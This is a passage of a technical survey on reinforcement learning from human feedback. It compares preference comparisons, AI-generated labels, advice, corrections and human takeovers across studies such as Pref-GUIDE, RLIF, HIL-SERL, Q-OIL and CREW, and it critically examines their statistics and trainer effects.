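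Lee and colleagues acted as the trainers in a smaller demonstration. They taught a backflip with 50 comparisons and got a four-legged robot to wave a leg with 200. They also used 200 comparisons to get a two-legged robot to walk on both legs, after it had received top scores under the standard reward formula by walking on only one.

### Human time and agent time

Comparison methods and live scoring can take similar amounts of human time, but they require very different amounts of practice from the agent. In the table, the steps for PEBBLE cover only the period in which it receives feedback. Warnell and colleagues estimated the robot figure for the 2017 method.

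| Method and task | Human judgements | Human time | Agent steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep COACH, Minecraft patrol | Under 100 signals | 10–15 min | 500 |
| Deep TAMER, Bowling | About 1,000 signals | 15 min | 18,000 |
| PEBBLE, simulated walking and running | 400–1,400 comparisons | None (simulated trainer) | 200,000–400,000 |
| Christiano and colleagues, simulated robots | 700 comparisons | 30–60 min | About 10 million |
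| Christiano and colleagues, Atari | 5,500 comparisons | About 5 hours | 50 million |

The table shows what kind of setting each algorithm suits, but it doesn't rank them, because the tasks differ in difficulty. At normal speed, 50 million Atari steps would take about 39 days, but a simulator ran them in about one day. Christiano and colleagues estimated that the computing cost $25 and the labour $36, at the US minimum wage. At these prices, it makes sense to save human time and let the agent practise.

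A physical robot can't practise as easily as a simulated one, so a method that needs few steps is more attractive. PEBBLE considerably reduces the number needed. If its one-second clips of 50 steps ran at normal speed, 400,000 steps would be a little over two hours of movement, although the robot may need to keep practising after the last comparison.

### Turning live scores into comparisons

A live trainer can't easily compare two clips, because she would have to stop watching the agent. *Pref-GUIDE* instead calculates comparisons from the scores she has already given. It uses recordings of the 50 trainers in the GUIDE study, which contain two scores per second, each paired with three consecutive images and the agent's actions.

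Ji and colleagues first looked for signs that trainers' standards had drifted. They used a pre-trained network to find clips that looked alike but came from different parts of a session, and many of these pairs had received very different scores. The pattern was clear in Find Treasure and 1v1 Hide-and-Seek, and weaker in Bowling.

This evidence consists of plots and example images, and drift isn't the only possible explanation. A distracted trainer would also score similar clips differently. So would an attentive trainer who remembered that the agent had already searched that corner, which three images might not show. A better test would measure whether the scores of similar clips differ more when more time separates them, as they would if drift were the cause.

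To limit the effect of drift, *Pref-GUIDE* compares only scores that a trainer gave close together in time. It takes a window of ten consecutive clips, covering five seconds, and forms all 45 possible pairs. The clip with the higher score wins, unless the scores differ by less than 5% of the feedback range (0.1 on GUIDE's scale from −1 to 1), in which case the pair counts as a tie. For example, scores of 0.30 and 0.36 tie, and 0.70 beats both. The window then moves forward by one clip.

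A ten-minute session with 1,200 scores yields 10,755 different pairs in this way. The pairs contain no new human judgements, but they give the reward model more examples to train on. They also leave out some of the information in the scores. If an agent spends ten seconds stuck in a corner and the trainer holds the mouse at −0.8 throughout, every comparison within that stretch is a tie. The model can learn that being stuck is bad only from the moments when the agent gets into or out of the corner, or from similar moments elsewhere.

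In the simpler version, Pref-GUIDE Individual, each trainer's comparisons train a separate reward model. Pref-GUIDE Voting then uses all 50 models to compare every pair of clips. If 30 models rank clip A higher, 10 rank the clips equally and 10 rank clip B higher, the label for A is (30 + 5) / 50 = 0.7. A final reward model learns from these labels, which reflect the level of agreement among the models.

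Both versions started from the agents saved when the human trainer left. The agents then learned for another 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in the other two tasks. The table reports the 15 trainers with the best cognitive test scores separately from the full group.

| Method | Top 15 trainers | All 50 trainers |
|---|---|---|
| Pref-GUIDE Individual | Better than GUIDE on all three tasks | Slightly worse than GUIDE in Find Treasure |
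| Pref-GUIDE Voting | Better than GUIDE on all three tasks | Better than GUIDE on all three tasks |

In Find Treasure and Hide-and-Seek, voting also beat the hand-designed dense reward, which the GUIDE study had treated as an upper bound. But voting needs many trainers, and fifty ten-minute sessions add up to more than eight hours of human time for each maze task, so its results don't show what one person can achieve in ten minutes. Pref-GUIDE Individual, which uses one person's ten minutes of feedback, improved reliably on GUIDE only when that feedback was good.

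Ji and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately. With data from the top 15 trainers, performance dropped noticeably when they compared scores from the whole session instead of a five-second window, and also when they removed the allowance for ties. The first result is probably the best evidence that drift, or something like it, does harm. For the voting version, they also trained a single model on everyone's comparisons at once, which did better than voting in Bowling but worse in the two maze tasks. A plain majority vote, which ignores how many models disagreed, did worse than the graded labels.

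The experiments didn't test the simpler remedy of subtracting the trainer's recent average from each score and continuing to predict scores. If that worked as well as comparing clips, the benefit would come from correcting the drift rather than from the comparisons themselves. Another useful control would have been an agent that continued training from the same saved point with the task reward alone.

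Reusing GUIDE's recordings made the comparison with GUIDE fairer, because both methods had the same human feedback. But it also means that Pref-GUIDE had no new group of trainers, and nobody has scored an agent while Pref-GUIDE was training it. So far, the improvement applies only to the period after the person leaves.

Trainers could also be helped to score more consistently. *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023) describes an interface that shows people four clips they have scored before whenever they score a new one, and lets them revise the old scores. In a small test with a simulated robot arm pressing a button, about 300 scores were enough to train a good policy. The interface suits recorded clips better than live training, because a person watching an agent live has no time to consult earlier examples.

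### Language models

Developers of language models adopted the comparison method for much the same reason. People are inconsistent when they score answers numerically, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, so they choose the better of two answers instead. A reward model learns from these choices, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to earn more predicted reward. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) sets out the standard two-step version, in which the reward model trains on a fixed set of comparisons before reinforcement learning begins. Developers can later collect more comparisons using answers from the updated model, which should help prevent failures like the one in Pong. Even then, labellers judge complete answers in batches. There is no reaction delay to correct, but a labeller doesn't see the model change in response to her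 choices, so she can't adapt her teaching to it.

### When an AI model makes the comparisons

An AI model can also replace the human labeller. In *RL-VLM-F* (2024), a vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, receives a description of the task and two images of the agent's work. It describes and compares the images, then gives a preference. A person only has to describe the task, but the agent learns the AI model's interpretation of it.

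These judgements are far from perfect. In *CoRe*, Ni, Lu and Cai (2026) had Gemini 2.0 Flash compare videos of simulated robots. It preferred the video showing more progress on the task in 51.5% of comparisons, preferred the one showing less in 15.0%, and expressed no preference in the remaining 33.5%. When it chose, it was right about 77% of the time with videos and about 73% with single images. Newer models may well do better.

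Ni and colleagues used 500 of these AI labels per task to train a reward model and to select among reward formulas that a language model had written as code. On seven robot-arm tasks, agents that used both rewards succeeded 99.0% of the time on average, compared with about 59% for the reward model alone and about 83% for the selected formula alone. Another way to cope with unreliable labels is to ask experts to judge some pairs and use their judgements to improve the AI judge, as *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026) does.

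*LAPP* (Jian, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to compare numerical records of a robot's movement, without any images. The records included the robot's speed, height and which feet were touching the ground, and the model compared them in batches of five pairs. *LAPP* added the reward learned from these choices to the task reward, which raised success from 92% to 99% on a task with two robot hands and a kettle. A full training run cost about $3. The language model could also influence the style of movement. A four-legged robot took 4.54 steps per second with instructions for quick steps and 1.67 with instructions for slow ones.

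LAPP's judge is meant to change its standards as training progresses. Early on it may prefer a robot that stands to one that lies down, and later it should judge how well the robot walks. Jian and colleagues therefore train the reward model only on recent comparisons. A robot learning to backflip completed a full turn with this method, but rotated only 39.6 degrees when they instead drew the same number of comparisons from the whole of training.

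## Advice, correction and takeover

Besides praising and criticising, a trainer can name an action for the agent to take (advice), say which way to adjust its last action, such as "more to the left" (correction), or take the controls and show the right behaviour (takeover). All three usually narrow the agent's search more than praise or criticism does.

Suppose one of four actions is right and the agent has no idea which. Advice identifies the right action, which gives the agent 2 bits of information. Praise for a guess also identifies it, but the agent guesses right only a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, "bad" rules out one action and leaves three. A judgement therefore gives about 0.8 bits on average.

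The gap can be wider when actions are continuous. *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) compared kinds of feedback on a billiards task in which a shot was good if its direction was within 5° of the right one. A random shot is good once in 36 tries on average. Feedback of "bad" then rules out 10 of the 360 degrees, whereas "further clockwise" rules out about half of them. A takeover provides even more information. If a robot acts ten times a second, three seconds of human control give it 30 examples of what to do, starting from a situation that its own actions led to.

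The richer signals also ask more of the trainer:

| Signal | What the trainer has to be able to do |
|---|---|
| "Good" or "bad" | Recognise good behaviour |
| Correction | See which way the action was off, but not by how much |
| Advice | Know the right action before the agent acts |
| Takeover | Carry out the right actions with the available controls, and start in time |

People don't necessarily prefer the kind of feedback that is easiest to give. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning in Minecraft with Action Advice* (Frazier and Riedl, 2019) cites research in which non-experts preferred giving advice to giving critique.

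### Advice: when to listen

An agent that follows every piece of advice also follows the bad ones. Lin, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Explore, Exploit or Listen*, let the agent decide at each step whether to listen. Their agent, a DQN, has to find an object in a maze, in a copy of Minecraft that the researchers built themselves. It loses 1 point per step and gains 100 for the object. Three checks determine what it does:

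1. **Exploration.** The agent acts at random with a probability that starts at 1, begins to fall after 600 episodes and reaches 1% after 2,000.
2. **Confidence.** If it doesn't explore, it compares its current loss l, a measure of the error in its predicted action values, with the highest loss so far, l_max. It turns to the trainer with probability 1 / (1 − ½ ln(l / l_max)).
3. **Consensus.** A running score tracks whether the trainer's advice matches the DQN's own choices. When they often disagree, the agent relies more on the DQN.

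At the highest loss, the agent always asks the trainer for advice, and at 1% of that loss it still asks 30% of the time. The trainer labels each available action as good or bad, and the agent picks at random among the good ones.

Lin and colleagues used a simulated trainer and averaged the results of 20 training sessions. In an easy maze, advice made no difference because the DQN soon found the way without it. In a hard maze, the DQN without advice sometimes got lucky but often ran out of time, while the agent with advice found the best route sooner and much more reliably. The benefit shrank as the advice got worse. When each label had only a 50% chance of being right, the agent did about as well as one with no trainer.

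This failure is reassuring because advice here only guides exploration, so useless advice just adds some random actions. But advice that was wrong more than half the time could do real harm.

The consensus check helped less than the confidence check. With a perfect trainer it slightly slowed learning, and with a poor one it seemed to cancel the benefit of the advice. One likely reason is that the check compares the trainer with a network that doesn't yet know the task, so early disagreement may count against good advice. The schedule would also be awkward for a person, who would have to wait 600 episodes before the agent used any advice.

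### Advice that lasts

Frazier and Riedl tested a simplified version, called Feedback Arbitration, in Minecraft itself, using Malmo. They dropped the consensus check and replaced the probability with a threshold. The agent relies on its own network only when the formula gives 0.25 or less, which requires a loss below about 0.25% of the highest loss so far.

Frazier and Riedl compared it with Newtonian Action Advice, in which advice stays in force for a while, like an object that keeps moving after a push. The trainer gives a compass direction, and the agent turns that way and walks for a set number of steps, two in their experiments. Samantha Krening had designed the method for small grids with a table of action values, and Frazier and Riedl replaced the table with a deep network.

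The agent had to cross a 20 by 20 map to reach a character on the far side. It lost half a point per action and earned 15,000 points for arriving, plus 1,500 each for reaching the entrance and the exit of a hedge corridor on the way. The corridor was the hard part because different stretches of hedge look the same but may require different actions.

The trainer was again a program. It gave advice 5% or 1% of the time, and the advice was right either always or half the time. Each agent trained for at least 250 episodes, in at least five sessions per method.

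Both agents learned much faster than a DQN with no trainer, even though they had 1,000 actions per episode and the DQN had 1,500. They did worse when advice was rarer or less accurate, but even the inaccurate advice was better than none. These results seem to conflict with those of Lin and colleagues because "50% accurate" means different things in the two studies. Labels that are right half the time are no better than chance, while a trainer who names the right one of four actions half the time does at least twice as well as chance.

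Newtonian Action Advice learned faster than Feedback Arbitration and did best when advice was frequent and accurate. It moved through the corridor steadily, while the other agents spent a lot of time along the hedges. After training, it needed fewer than 40 episodes to relearn the task on a map rotated by 90 degrees.

When advice was frequent, the two agents used it about equally often, 73 and 76 times per episode. Across all conditions, the Newtonian agent used it 57 times and the other 42. Frazier and Riedl suspect that Feedback Arbitration became confident while following the hedge and stopped using the advice. Measuring confidence by loss has this weakness because a network can predict the results of a bad policy very accurately.

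Some of the Newtonian agent's advantage may come from getting more guidance from each piece of advice. "North" can make it turn and take two steps forward, whereas each piece of advice gives the other agent a single action.

### Correction: which way to change

Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks*, call their method Deep COACH, or D-COACH. Here COACH stands for "COrrective Advice Communicated by Humans", so this is not the COACH of MacGlashan and colleagues. D-COACH computes a better action and trains the policy to imitate it:

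target = a + h × e

For each part of the action a, such as steering or braking, the trainer's signal h is +1, −1 or 0, and e is a fixed step size. Suppose a car's steering runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right). If the car steers at 0.3 and the trainer presses "left" (h = −1), then with e = 1, as in the experiments, the target is 0.3 − 1 = −0.7. One update moves the policy only part of the way to the target, so the trainer can keep pressing until the steering looks right, without having to choose a number. The method does not require a task reward.

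Ten people, each with about five minutes of practice, trained agents to balance a pole and to drive a simulated racing car from screen images. Their agents learned much faster than DDPG. An experienced trainer spent about 75 minutes on the racing car and reached an average score of 903, above the 900 that counts as solving the task. Published deep reinforcement learning agents had scored between 343 and 906. The method also taught a small real robot to follow a track using its onboard camera.

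In the racing task, the designers helped the trainers by letting one key press correct two things at once. "Left" also eased off the accelerator, and "forward" also released the brake.

Pérez-Dattari and colleagues used a simulated trainer to test whether agents learn more from corrections when they store them in a replay buffer and reuse them. An agent with a buffer, whose corrections were wrong 20% of the time, learned more than an agent with perfect corrections and no buffer.

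D-COACH can only use a correction when a person gives it. *CueLearner* trains a network to predict the correction for any state and action, so that the trainer can leave. The agent proposes an action, then repeatedly adds the predicted correction until the changes become very small. If each correction is about 20°, a direction that is 60° off takes roughly three rounds to fix. During training, the agent refines its actions this way in every second episode, and it learns action values from the task reward throughout.

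Schiavi and colleagues counted how many labels different kinds of guidance needed on two tasks with sparse rewards. In one, the agent had to pocket billiard balls. In the other, a four-legged robot had to reach a goal without hitting anything.

| Guidance | Billiards | Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections | 500–1,000 labels | 350–500 labels |
| "Good" or "bad" | About 5 times as many | Almost 10 times as many |
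| Demonstrated actions | About as many as corrections | 50–100 labels |

In billiards, corrections cut the training steps by about a third. Demonstrations were far more efficient in navigation, probably because walking towards the goal usually works and an agent can learn to do this from a few examples.

Programs supplied the labels for this comparison. In a final test, the researchers gave 500 corrections themselves, choosing between "already optimal", "clockwise" and "counterclockwise". This took less than 40 minutes, or about five seconds per label. The resulting policy, trained entirely in simulation, steered a real robot through several obstacle courses with few collisions.

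Corrections work best for small changes. When Schiavi and colleagues rotated a trained robot's distance sensor by 15°, its success rate fell from 93% to 72%, and 500 corrections raised it to 82%. In a new environment with doorways and narrow corridors, the robot sometimes needed to change direction by more than 60°. Allowing changes of up to 180° lowered its success rate from 68% to 61% and raised collisions from 4% to 21%.

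### Takeover: copying the rescue

DAgger, an older imitation learning method, lets the agent act and asks an expert what she would have done in each situation. This is hard when the expert is driving a car. If the car ignores her steering, or control switches randomly between her and the agent, she can't feel the effect of her actions and may start to overcorrect.

In *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), a person watches the agent drive, takes over when she judges that it is in danger, and keeps full control until she chooses to hand it back. The agent then learns to imitate what she did during the takeovers, along with some earlier demonstrations.

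They tested this with a real car on a two-lane road, steering around parked cars that existed only in software. Each method started from 10,000 recorded actions and added about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In the final test, the agent trained with HG-DAgger had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger agent had one collision and left the road once, while an agent trained only on demonstrations had one collision and left the road six times. These last two agents each drove only about a kilometre, and Kelly and colleagues warn that the results have limited statistical significance.

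They also used the takeovers to set a threshold for danger. Their agent was an ensemble of networks, and they measured its uncertainty by the spread of the networks' outputs. The threshold was the average uncertainty at the most recent takeovers. In simulation, agents that started in situations above the threshold had 12 times as many collisions per metre as those that started below it.

HG-DAgger has the usual limits of imitation learning. The agent learns to recover from dangerous situations only as well as the trainer did, and it may learn to brake late instead of avoiding the danger.

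### Takeover as a penalty

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) is based on the idea that noticing a mistake is easier than correcting it well. The agent receives −1 for the step just before a takeover and 0 for every other step, then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to avoid the penalty. Because later penalties lower the values of earlier actions, the agent can learn to stay out of situations that lead to takeovers. The method needs no task reward, and the trainer's own actions don't have to be good.

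The theory makes this more precise. Under the method's assumptions, the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most

min(gap of the trainer's standard, gap of the trainer's actions) + δε / (1 − γ)

The first gap is how far the policy the trainer judges by falls short of the best one, and the second is the same shortfall for the policy she follows when she takes over. δ is how much worse an action must be than her own before she objects, and ε reflects how often the learned policy differs from these two policies. The corresponding limit for DAgger contains only the second gap, so a trainer who judges actions well but performs them poorly should get more out of *RLIF* than out of DAgger.

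The simulated trainers in the experiments judged actions using a separate estimate of action values, and took over with about 95% probability when their own action was sufficiently better than the agent's. The scores below are scaled so that 100 is expert performance.

| Task and trainer's own score | RLIF | RLIF, takeovers at random | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand, about 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
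| Turning a pen in a robot hand, about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Two-legged walking, about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| One-legged hopping, about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

Good timing clearly helped. But the hopping agent reached 75 even with random takeovers, so something besides timing must have contributed to its score. Performance fell when the researchers made the trainers' value estimates less accurate.

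With a real person supervising a robot arm, the method learned to fit a peg into a tight hole with 100% success in 20 minutes, including resets. It also learned to unfold a cloth with 95% success.

### Takeover with a task reward

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, which adds a simple task reward. Before training, a person operates the robot to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. A classifier learns from these examples to recognise success in camera images, and it gives a reward only when the task is complete. The person also records 20 to 30 demonstrations, then supervises the robot and takes over with a 3D mouse when the robot gets stuck.

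The system keeps human actions in one buffer and everything the robot experiences in another, with takeovers stored in both. Each update draws half its data from each buffer. Human actions therefore strongly influence learning even when they make up a small share of the total data, but the agent can still learn better ones.

The robots reached 100% success on every task, mostly after one to two and a half hours of training. Imitation learning with the same amount of human data averaged 49.7%.

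| Task | Training time | Imitation | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% |
| Clipping a cable into place | 1.25 h | 95% | 100% |
| Fitting a car dashboard with two arms | 2 h | 41% | 100% |
| Threading a timing belt with two arms | 6 h | 2% | 100% |

They were also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per task against 9.6 for imitation. Live takeovers don't explain all of these results, because the robot also learned to whip a block out of a Jenga tower using only demonstrations and the task reward. That movement was too quick for anyone to intervene usefully.

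The researchers advise trainers to make short corrections and then return control to the robot. If a trainer repeatedly finishes the task for the robot, the reward also raises the estimated value of the bad position the robot was in when the trainer took over, which is another credit assignment problem.

*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this directly by lowering the values of up to ten robot actions (one second of movement) before each takeover, relative to an action learned from successful human experience. The trainer can also mark a situation as beyond rescue. The robot can improve on human actions but must stay close to them. On five real tasks, including plug insertion and unscrewing a bottle cap, the system reached 90% success after 18 to 63 minutes of active training and finished between 91.7% and 100%. It did better overall than HIL-SERL and HG-DAgger.

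### Do people take over when the agent is doing badly?

*RLIF* depends on the trainer intervening when and only when the agent is doing badly. If she misses mistakes, bad behaviour goes unpunished, and if she takes over for other reasons, the agent is penalised for behaving well.

*Q-OIL* directly tested what prompts people to take over from a robot. Eight people supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks, producing 24 training runs and about 200,000 steps. The researchers trained an expert agent for each task and used its value estimates to judge every action. The robot's actions were about as good just before takeovers as at other times, so single bad actions didn't explain when people stepped in. Takeovers instead followed a lack of progress, with the value of the robot's situation staying flat or falling over several steps.

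"Doing badly" is therefore a reasonable description if it refers to a stretch of behaviour, but not if it refers to the latest action. Even then the link is loose. The researchers tried to predict takeovers in data they had set aside:

| Rule for predicting a takeover | Predictions that were right | Takeovers it caught |
|---|---|---|
| At random, at the human rate | 8% | 8% |
| The current action is poor | 11% | 45% |
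| Recent progress is low | 18% | 61% |

The progress rule was about twice as precise as chance, but it missed 39% of takeovers, and most of its predictions were false alarms. Some of these errors may only be a matter of timing. If a person lets a robot struggle for two seconds before stepping in, the rule's prediction of a takeover will look wrong for most of that time.

People also take over to teach. HIL-SERL's trainers deliberately intervene more at the start, to show the robot ways of completing the task from different positions. *RLIF* would treat each of these interventions as negative feedback.

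The takeovers were often clumsy. The average human action during a takeover implied a route to the goal 3.16 times as long as the expert agent's, compared with 1.91 times for actions in prepared demonstrations. In 30% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from success than when the person stepped in. This is a problem for methods that simply copy the trainer.

*Q-OIL* treats takeovers as suggestions worth trying. *RLIF* penalises the step before a takeover, while *Q-OIL* adds a bonus b to the steps within it. An ordinary learner would pass this bonus back to earlier steps, so getting stuck would look valuable because it brings help. To prevent this, the agent keeps two estimates of action value. One, Q_task, learns from the task reward alone. The other guides the policy, and its target is

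task reward + b + γ × Q_task(next state, next action)

The bonus affects the value of the human action but never enters Q_task, so it can't spread back to earlier states. As takeovers become rarer, they make up less of the stored experience, and the bonus matters less. A weak imitation term also pushes the policy towards what the person did.

Four people then trained six methods on two simulated tasks. *Q-OIL* did best and HG-DAgger learned something, but *RLIF* failed to learn within the limit of 8,000 or 12,000 steps. HIL-SERL's method, which doesn't rely on the premise, also failed, so the result doesn't prove that the premise was at fault. On three tasks with a real robot arm and a single trainer, *Q-OIL* raised success by 10 to 50% over other methods with almost 30% less human effort. It also improved a pre-trained two-armed robot, which then put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket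 in 50% of attempts. The best competing method never completed the task, although its trainer took control 36 times, compared with 17 for *Q-OIL*.

The participants in the takeover study already knew how to operate robots remotely, and nothing was at stake in the simulation. The expert agent's values measured only how quickly the robot would finish, so taking over because the arm was about to scrape the table would have counted as unjustified.

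## How far results depend on the trainer

An agent's performance can depend heavily on who trains it. Li and colleagues used TAMER to teach an agent Infinite Mario, a version of Super Mario Bros in which finishing a level earns 100 points. When Li trained it on the easiest level, the agent reached 120 points within 12 episodes, while a standard reinforcement learner took about 500 episodes. Members of the public then trained the same kind of agent for up to 15 minutes each, in a game with three levels. Their agents fell into three clusters according to the level they usually reached, and those in the weakest cluster usually got no further than the first level.

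Researchers use themselves, recruited people or programs as trainers.

| Trainer | What a study can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| The authors | Whether the method works for someone who knows what it needs | How well it works for anyone else |
| Recruited people | How well the method works for people who don't know how it was built, and how much they differ | Small differences between algorithms, unless the group is large |
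| Programs | How learning changes with one factor, such as the error rate, over many runs | How people would respond to the agent |

A study in which the authors act as trainers, such as the Deep COACH trial in Minecraft, is most informative when the method fails, because other people are unlikely to succeed where its designers couldn't. Recruiting people is expensive, and studies in this field usually use fewer than five, according to *CREW*.

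### Programs in place of people

Karalus and Lindner built a typical simulated trainer. They trained an agent by ordinary reinforcement learning until it could solve the task, then used its policy to judge the learner's actions. They could set how often the program gave feedback and how often that feedback was random. They chose a program partly because studies with only a few people can give misleading results by chance. *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback* (2019) adds that human inconsistency and limited attention make it hard to compare algorithms fairly. Its tests therefore used a simulated trainer to compare methods and measure the effect of errors, and people to check that the method worked in practice.

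But random errors are a poor model of human errors. If a program gives the wrong signal 20% of the time at random, then after ten signals about the same action, the wrong ones outnumber the right ones less than 1% of the time, so the agent can average the errors away. In an extreme case, a person might judge perfectly for the first 12 minutes of a 15-minute session and wrongly for the last three. Her error rate is also about 20%, but all her mistakes concern whatever the agent was doing at the end. If the agent had only just learned to reach the hardest part of the task, nearly everything it learned about that part would be wrong.

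Results also depend on when the trainer is silent. A program that responds to a random third of the agent's actions still gives feedback on every part of the task. If a person instead responds to everything for the first five minutes of a 15-minute session and then stops, the feedback also covers a third of the session, but the agent gets none on anything it first tries later.

*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) lists three differences between its labelling program and a human labeller. The program gave exact total rewards, whereas people find it easier to rank or to say "good" or "bad". It labelled more of the data than would be practical for people, and it made no mistakes. The researchers modelled only the mistakes, by adding noise.

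*Newtonian Action Advice* (2018) points out that a simulated trainer never gets frustrated or confused, so a simulation can't reveal that a method is unpleasant to use. The researchers therefore tested their method first with simulated trainers and then with people, who taught an agent to rescue an injured person from a radiation leak.

People sometimes train agents better than programs do. In a Pac-Man experiment in *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2018), agents learned better from people than from a simulated trainer that gave advice on the same schedule. The program criticised any action that differed from its own winning policy, even if the action was another way to win, whereas a person could approve of several good strategies. Similarly, Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their program's random mistakes included advice no person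 would give, such as repeatedly telling the agent to walk into a wall.

*Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) compares a program with one person as advisers. Without advice, the agent's total reward was 698. The researchers artificially made both advisers' advice less certain:

| Added uncertainty | Program, advising on 20% of states | Person, advising on 10% of states |
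|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,915 | 9,768 |
| 0.2 | 8,949 | 8,538 |
| 0.4 | 5,216 | 6,121 |
| 0.6 | 2,178 | 3,489 |
| 0.8 | 524 | 1,126 |

When uncertainty was high, the person's advice helped more than the program's, even though it covered half as many states. The person may have chosen more useful states to advise on. But this result comes from a single person. The uncertainty was also synthetic for both advisers, so the experiment didn't measure what happens when an adviser is actually unsure or tired.

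Human trainers may therefore get better or worse results than a simulated trainer. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* reports that results with simulated and human trainers can differ, and calls for research into which features of human feedback cause the difference.

### Fifty trainers on the CREW platform

CREW is a software platform, built on the Unity game engine, that lets people watch and train agents over a network. Because it can run many sessions in parallel, its designers at Duke University were able to test 50 trainers in a week. They recruited people on campus with flyers and emails and paid them $20 each. Tests and training took about 40 minutes. Participants spent ten minutes on cognitive tests, then trained an agent for five minutes on Bowling and ten minutes each on Find Treasure and 1v1 Hide-and-Seek, the tasks that GUIDE also used. Videos explained each task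 and told participants to keep clicking "positive" or "negative".

The algorithm was c-Deep TAMER, an extension of Deep TAMER to continuous actions. Deep TAMER compares its predictions for every available action, which is impossible when an action is a point on a map. The extension therefore uses two networks. The feedback model Ĥ takes both a state and an action as input, and a second network, the actor A, proposes an action for each state. After a signal h, the agent adjusts

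- the feedback model, to reduce (Ĥ(s, a) − h)²
- the actor, to increase Ĥ(s, A(s))

The actor shifts its choice toward actions for which the feedback model predicts more approval. The agent adds a little random noise to its actions to keep exploring. As in Deep TAMER, it learns from stored signals and ignores the task reward. The feedback model may overrate actions unlike those the agent has usually tried, and the actor may then settle on one of them.

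*CREW* compares the result with DDPG, with SAC (another method that learns from the task reward) and with an agent that received a hand-designed dense reward. The clearest results come from the 15 trainers with the best test scores:

| Task | c-Deep TAMER with the top 15 trainers |
|---|---|
| Bowling | About 10 points above DDPG and SAC, out of a possible 100 |
| Find Treasure | Learned faster than DDPG and SAC, but did worse than the dense reward |
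| 1v1 Hide-and-Seek | About the same as DDPG and SAC |

The results for all 50 trainers showed a similar pattern, but their agents did less well on average. The Bowling figure is the least certain because each test of an agent was a single game of ten rolls, and because c-Deep TAMER made more than twice as many updates as the other methods (1,358 against 600), though each update used far fewer examples. In Find Treasure, c-Deep TAMER made slightly fewer updates than the others, so extra updates can't explain its faster learning there.

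The designers take the hide-and-seek result as a sign that c-Deep TAMER has difficulty with complex tasks. The result can also be read more favourably, because c-Deep TAMER did about as well with ten minutes of clicking and no task reward as DDPG and SAC did with the task reward.

### Do cognitive tests predict who trains well?

Before they trained anything, participants in both CREW and GUIDE took six short tests:

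| Test | What the participant does |
|---|---|
| Eye alignment | Lines up a ball with a target on the other side of the screen |
| Reflex | Clicks as soon as the screen turns from yellow to green |
| Theory of behaviour | Watches a ball move in a fixed pattern and predicts where it will be a second after it restarts |
| Mental rotation | Finds the one piece of three that can't be rotated to match a target |
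| Mental fitting | Finds the one piece of three that fits a target |
| Spatial mapping | Watches an agent move through a maze with a limited view, then picks out the right maze |

In CREW, nearly everyone did equally well on spatial mapping, so the researchers left it out. They removed outliers and then compared the other five tests and an overall score with the agents' results on each task and in total, which makes 24 comparisons. *CREW* describes seven significant links, all positive:

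| Agent's result | Linked test scores |
|---|---|
| Find Treasure | Theory of behaviour, mental rotation, mental fitting |
| 1v1 Hide-and-Seek | Reflex |
| Total over the three tasks | Mental rotation, mental fitting, overall score |

With 24 comparisons and the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant link on average. If the comparisons were independent, the probability of at least one would be 71%. The researchers don't mention correcting for this. A simple correction would require a p-value below about 0.002 for each link instead of 0.05.

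Seven is well above one, so there is probably some real connection between test scores and training. But the seven findings aren't independent. The total includes the Find Treasure score, for example, so anything linked to one will tend to be linked to the other. The link between reflexes and hide-and-seek is plausible, but it is a single result and could easily be a coincidence.

In GUIDE, Zhang and colleagues again found that mental rotation and mental fitting best predicted overall success, and that reflexes were linked to success at hide-and-seek. They also report a Pearson correlation of 7.522 (p = 0.001) between participants' test ranking and their agents' performance, which is impossible because a Pearson correlation always lies between −1 and 1. The conference version repeats the figure. It may be the slope of a regression line, which can exceed 1. If the p-value is correct and the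 analysis included all 50 people, the true correlation would be about 0.45, and test results would account for roughly a fifth of the variation between agents. The top 15 trainers also had better average results, which supports the direction of the link, but without a corrected figure it is safer not to rely on its size.

The two studies may not be independent either. Both had 50 participants, the same six tests and the same $20 payment. GUIDE's paper allots ten minutes of feedback to each task, but *Pref-GUIDE*, which reuses the data, gives five minutes for Bowling, as in CREW. One description of CREW says its sessions lasted an hour and a half, which would leave enough time to train GUIDE's agents after the 40 minutes spent on the tests and c-Deep TAMER. This suggests that the same people took part in both studies, but neither paper confirms it. Until someone does, the two sets of correlations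 should count as one piece of evidence.

If the same participants trained both algorithms, the order also matters, and the papers don't report it. Practice would favour the second algorithm, while tiredness would favour the first.

The correlations also don't show that spatial ability makes someone a good trainer. People who try hard at the tests probably try hard at the training too, and people who often play video games may be better at both.

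In practice, knowing how many people can train a good agent is more useful than knowing which test predicts who can. Zhang and colleagues plotted the share of trainers whose agents reached various scores. GUIDE and c-Deep TAMER had similar results in Bowling, but in the two maze tasks more trainers reached each score with GUIDE. The task reward, which only GUIDE's agents received, may explain much of this difference, because it let them improve even with a poor trainer.

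### Keeping the trainer interested

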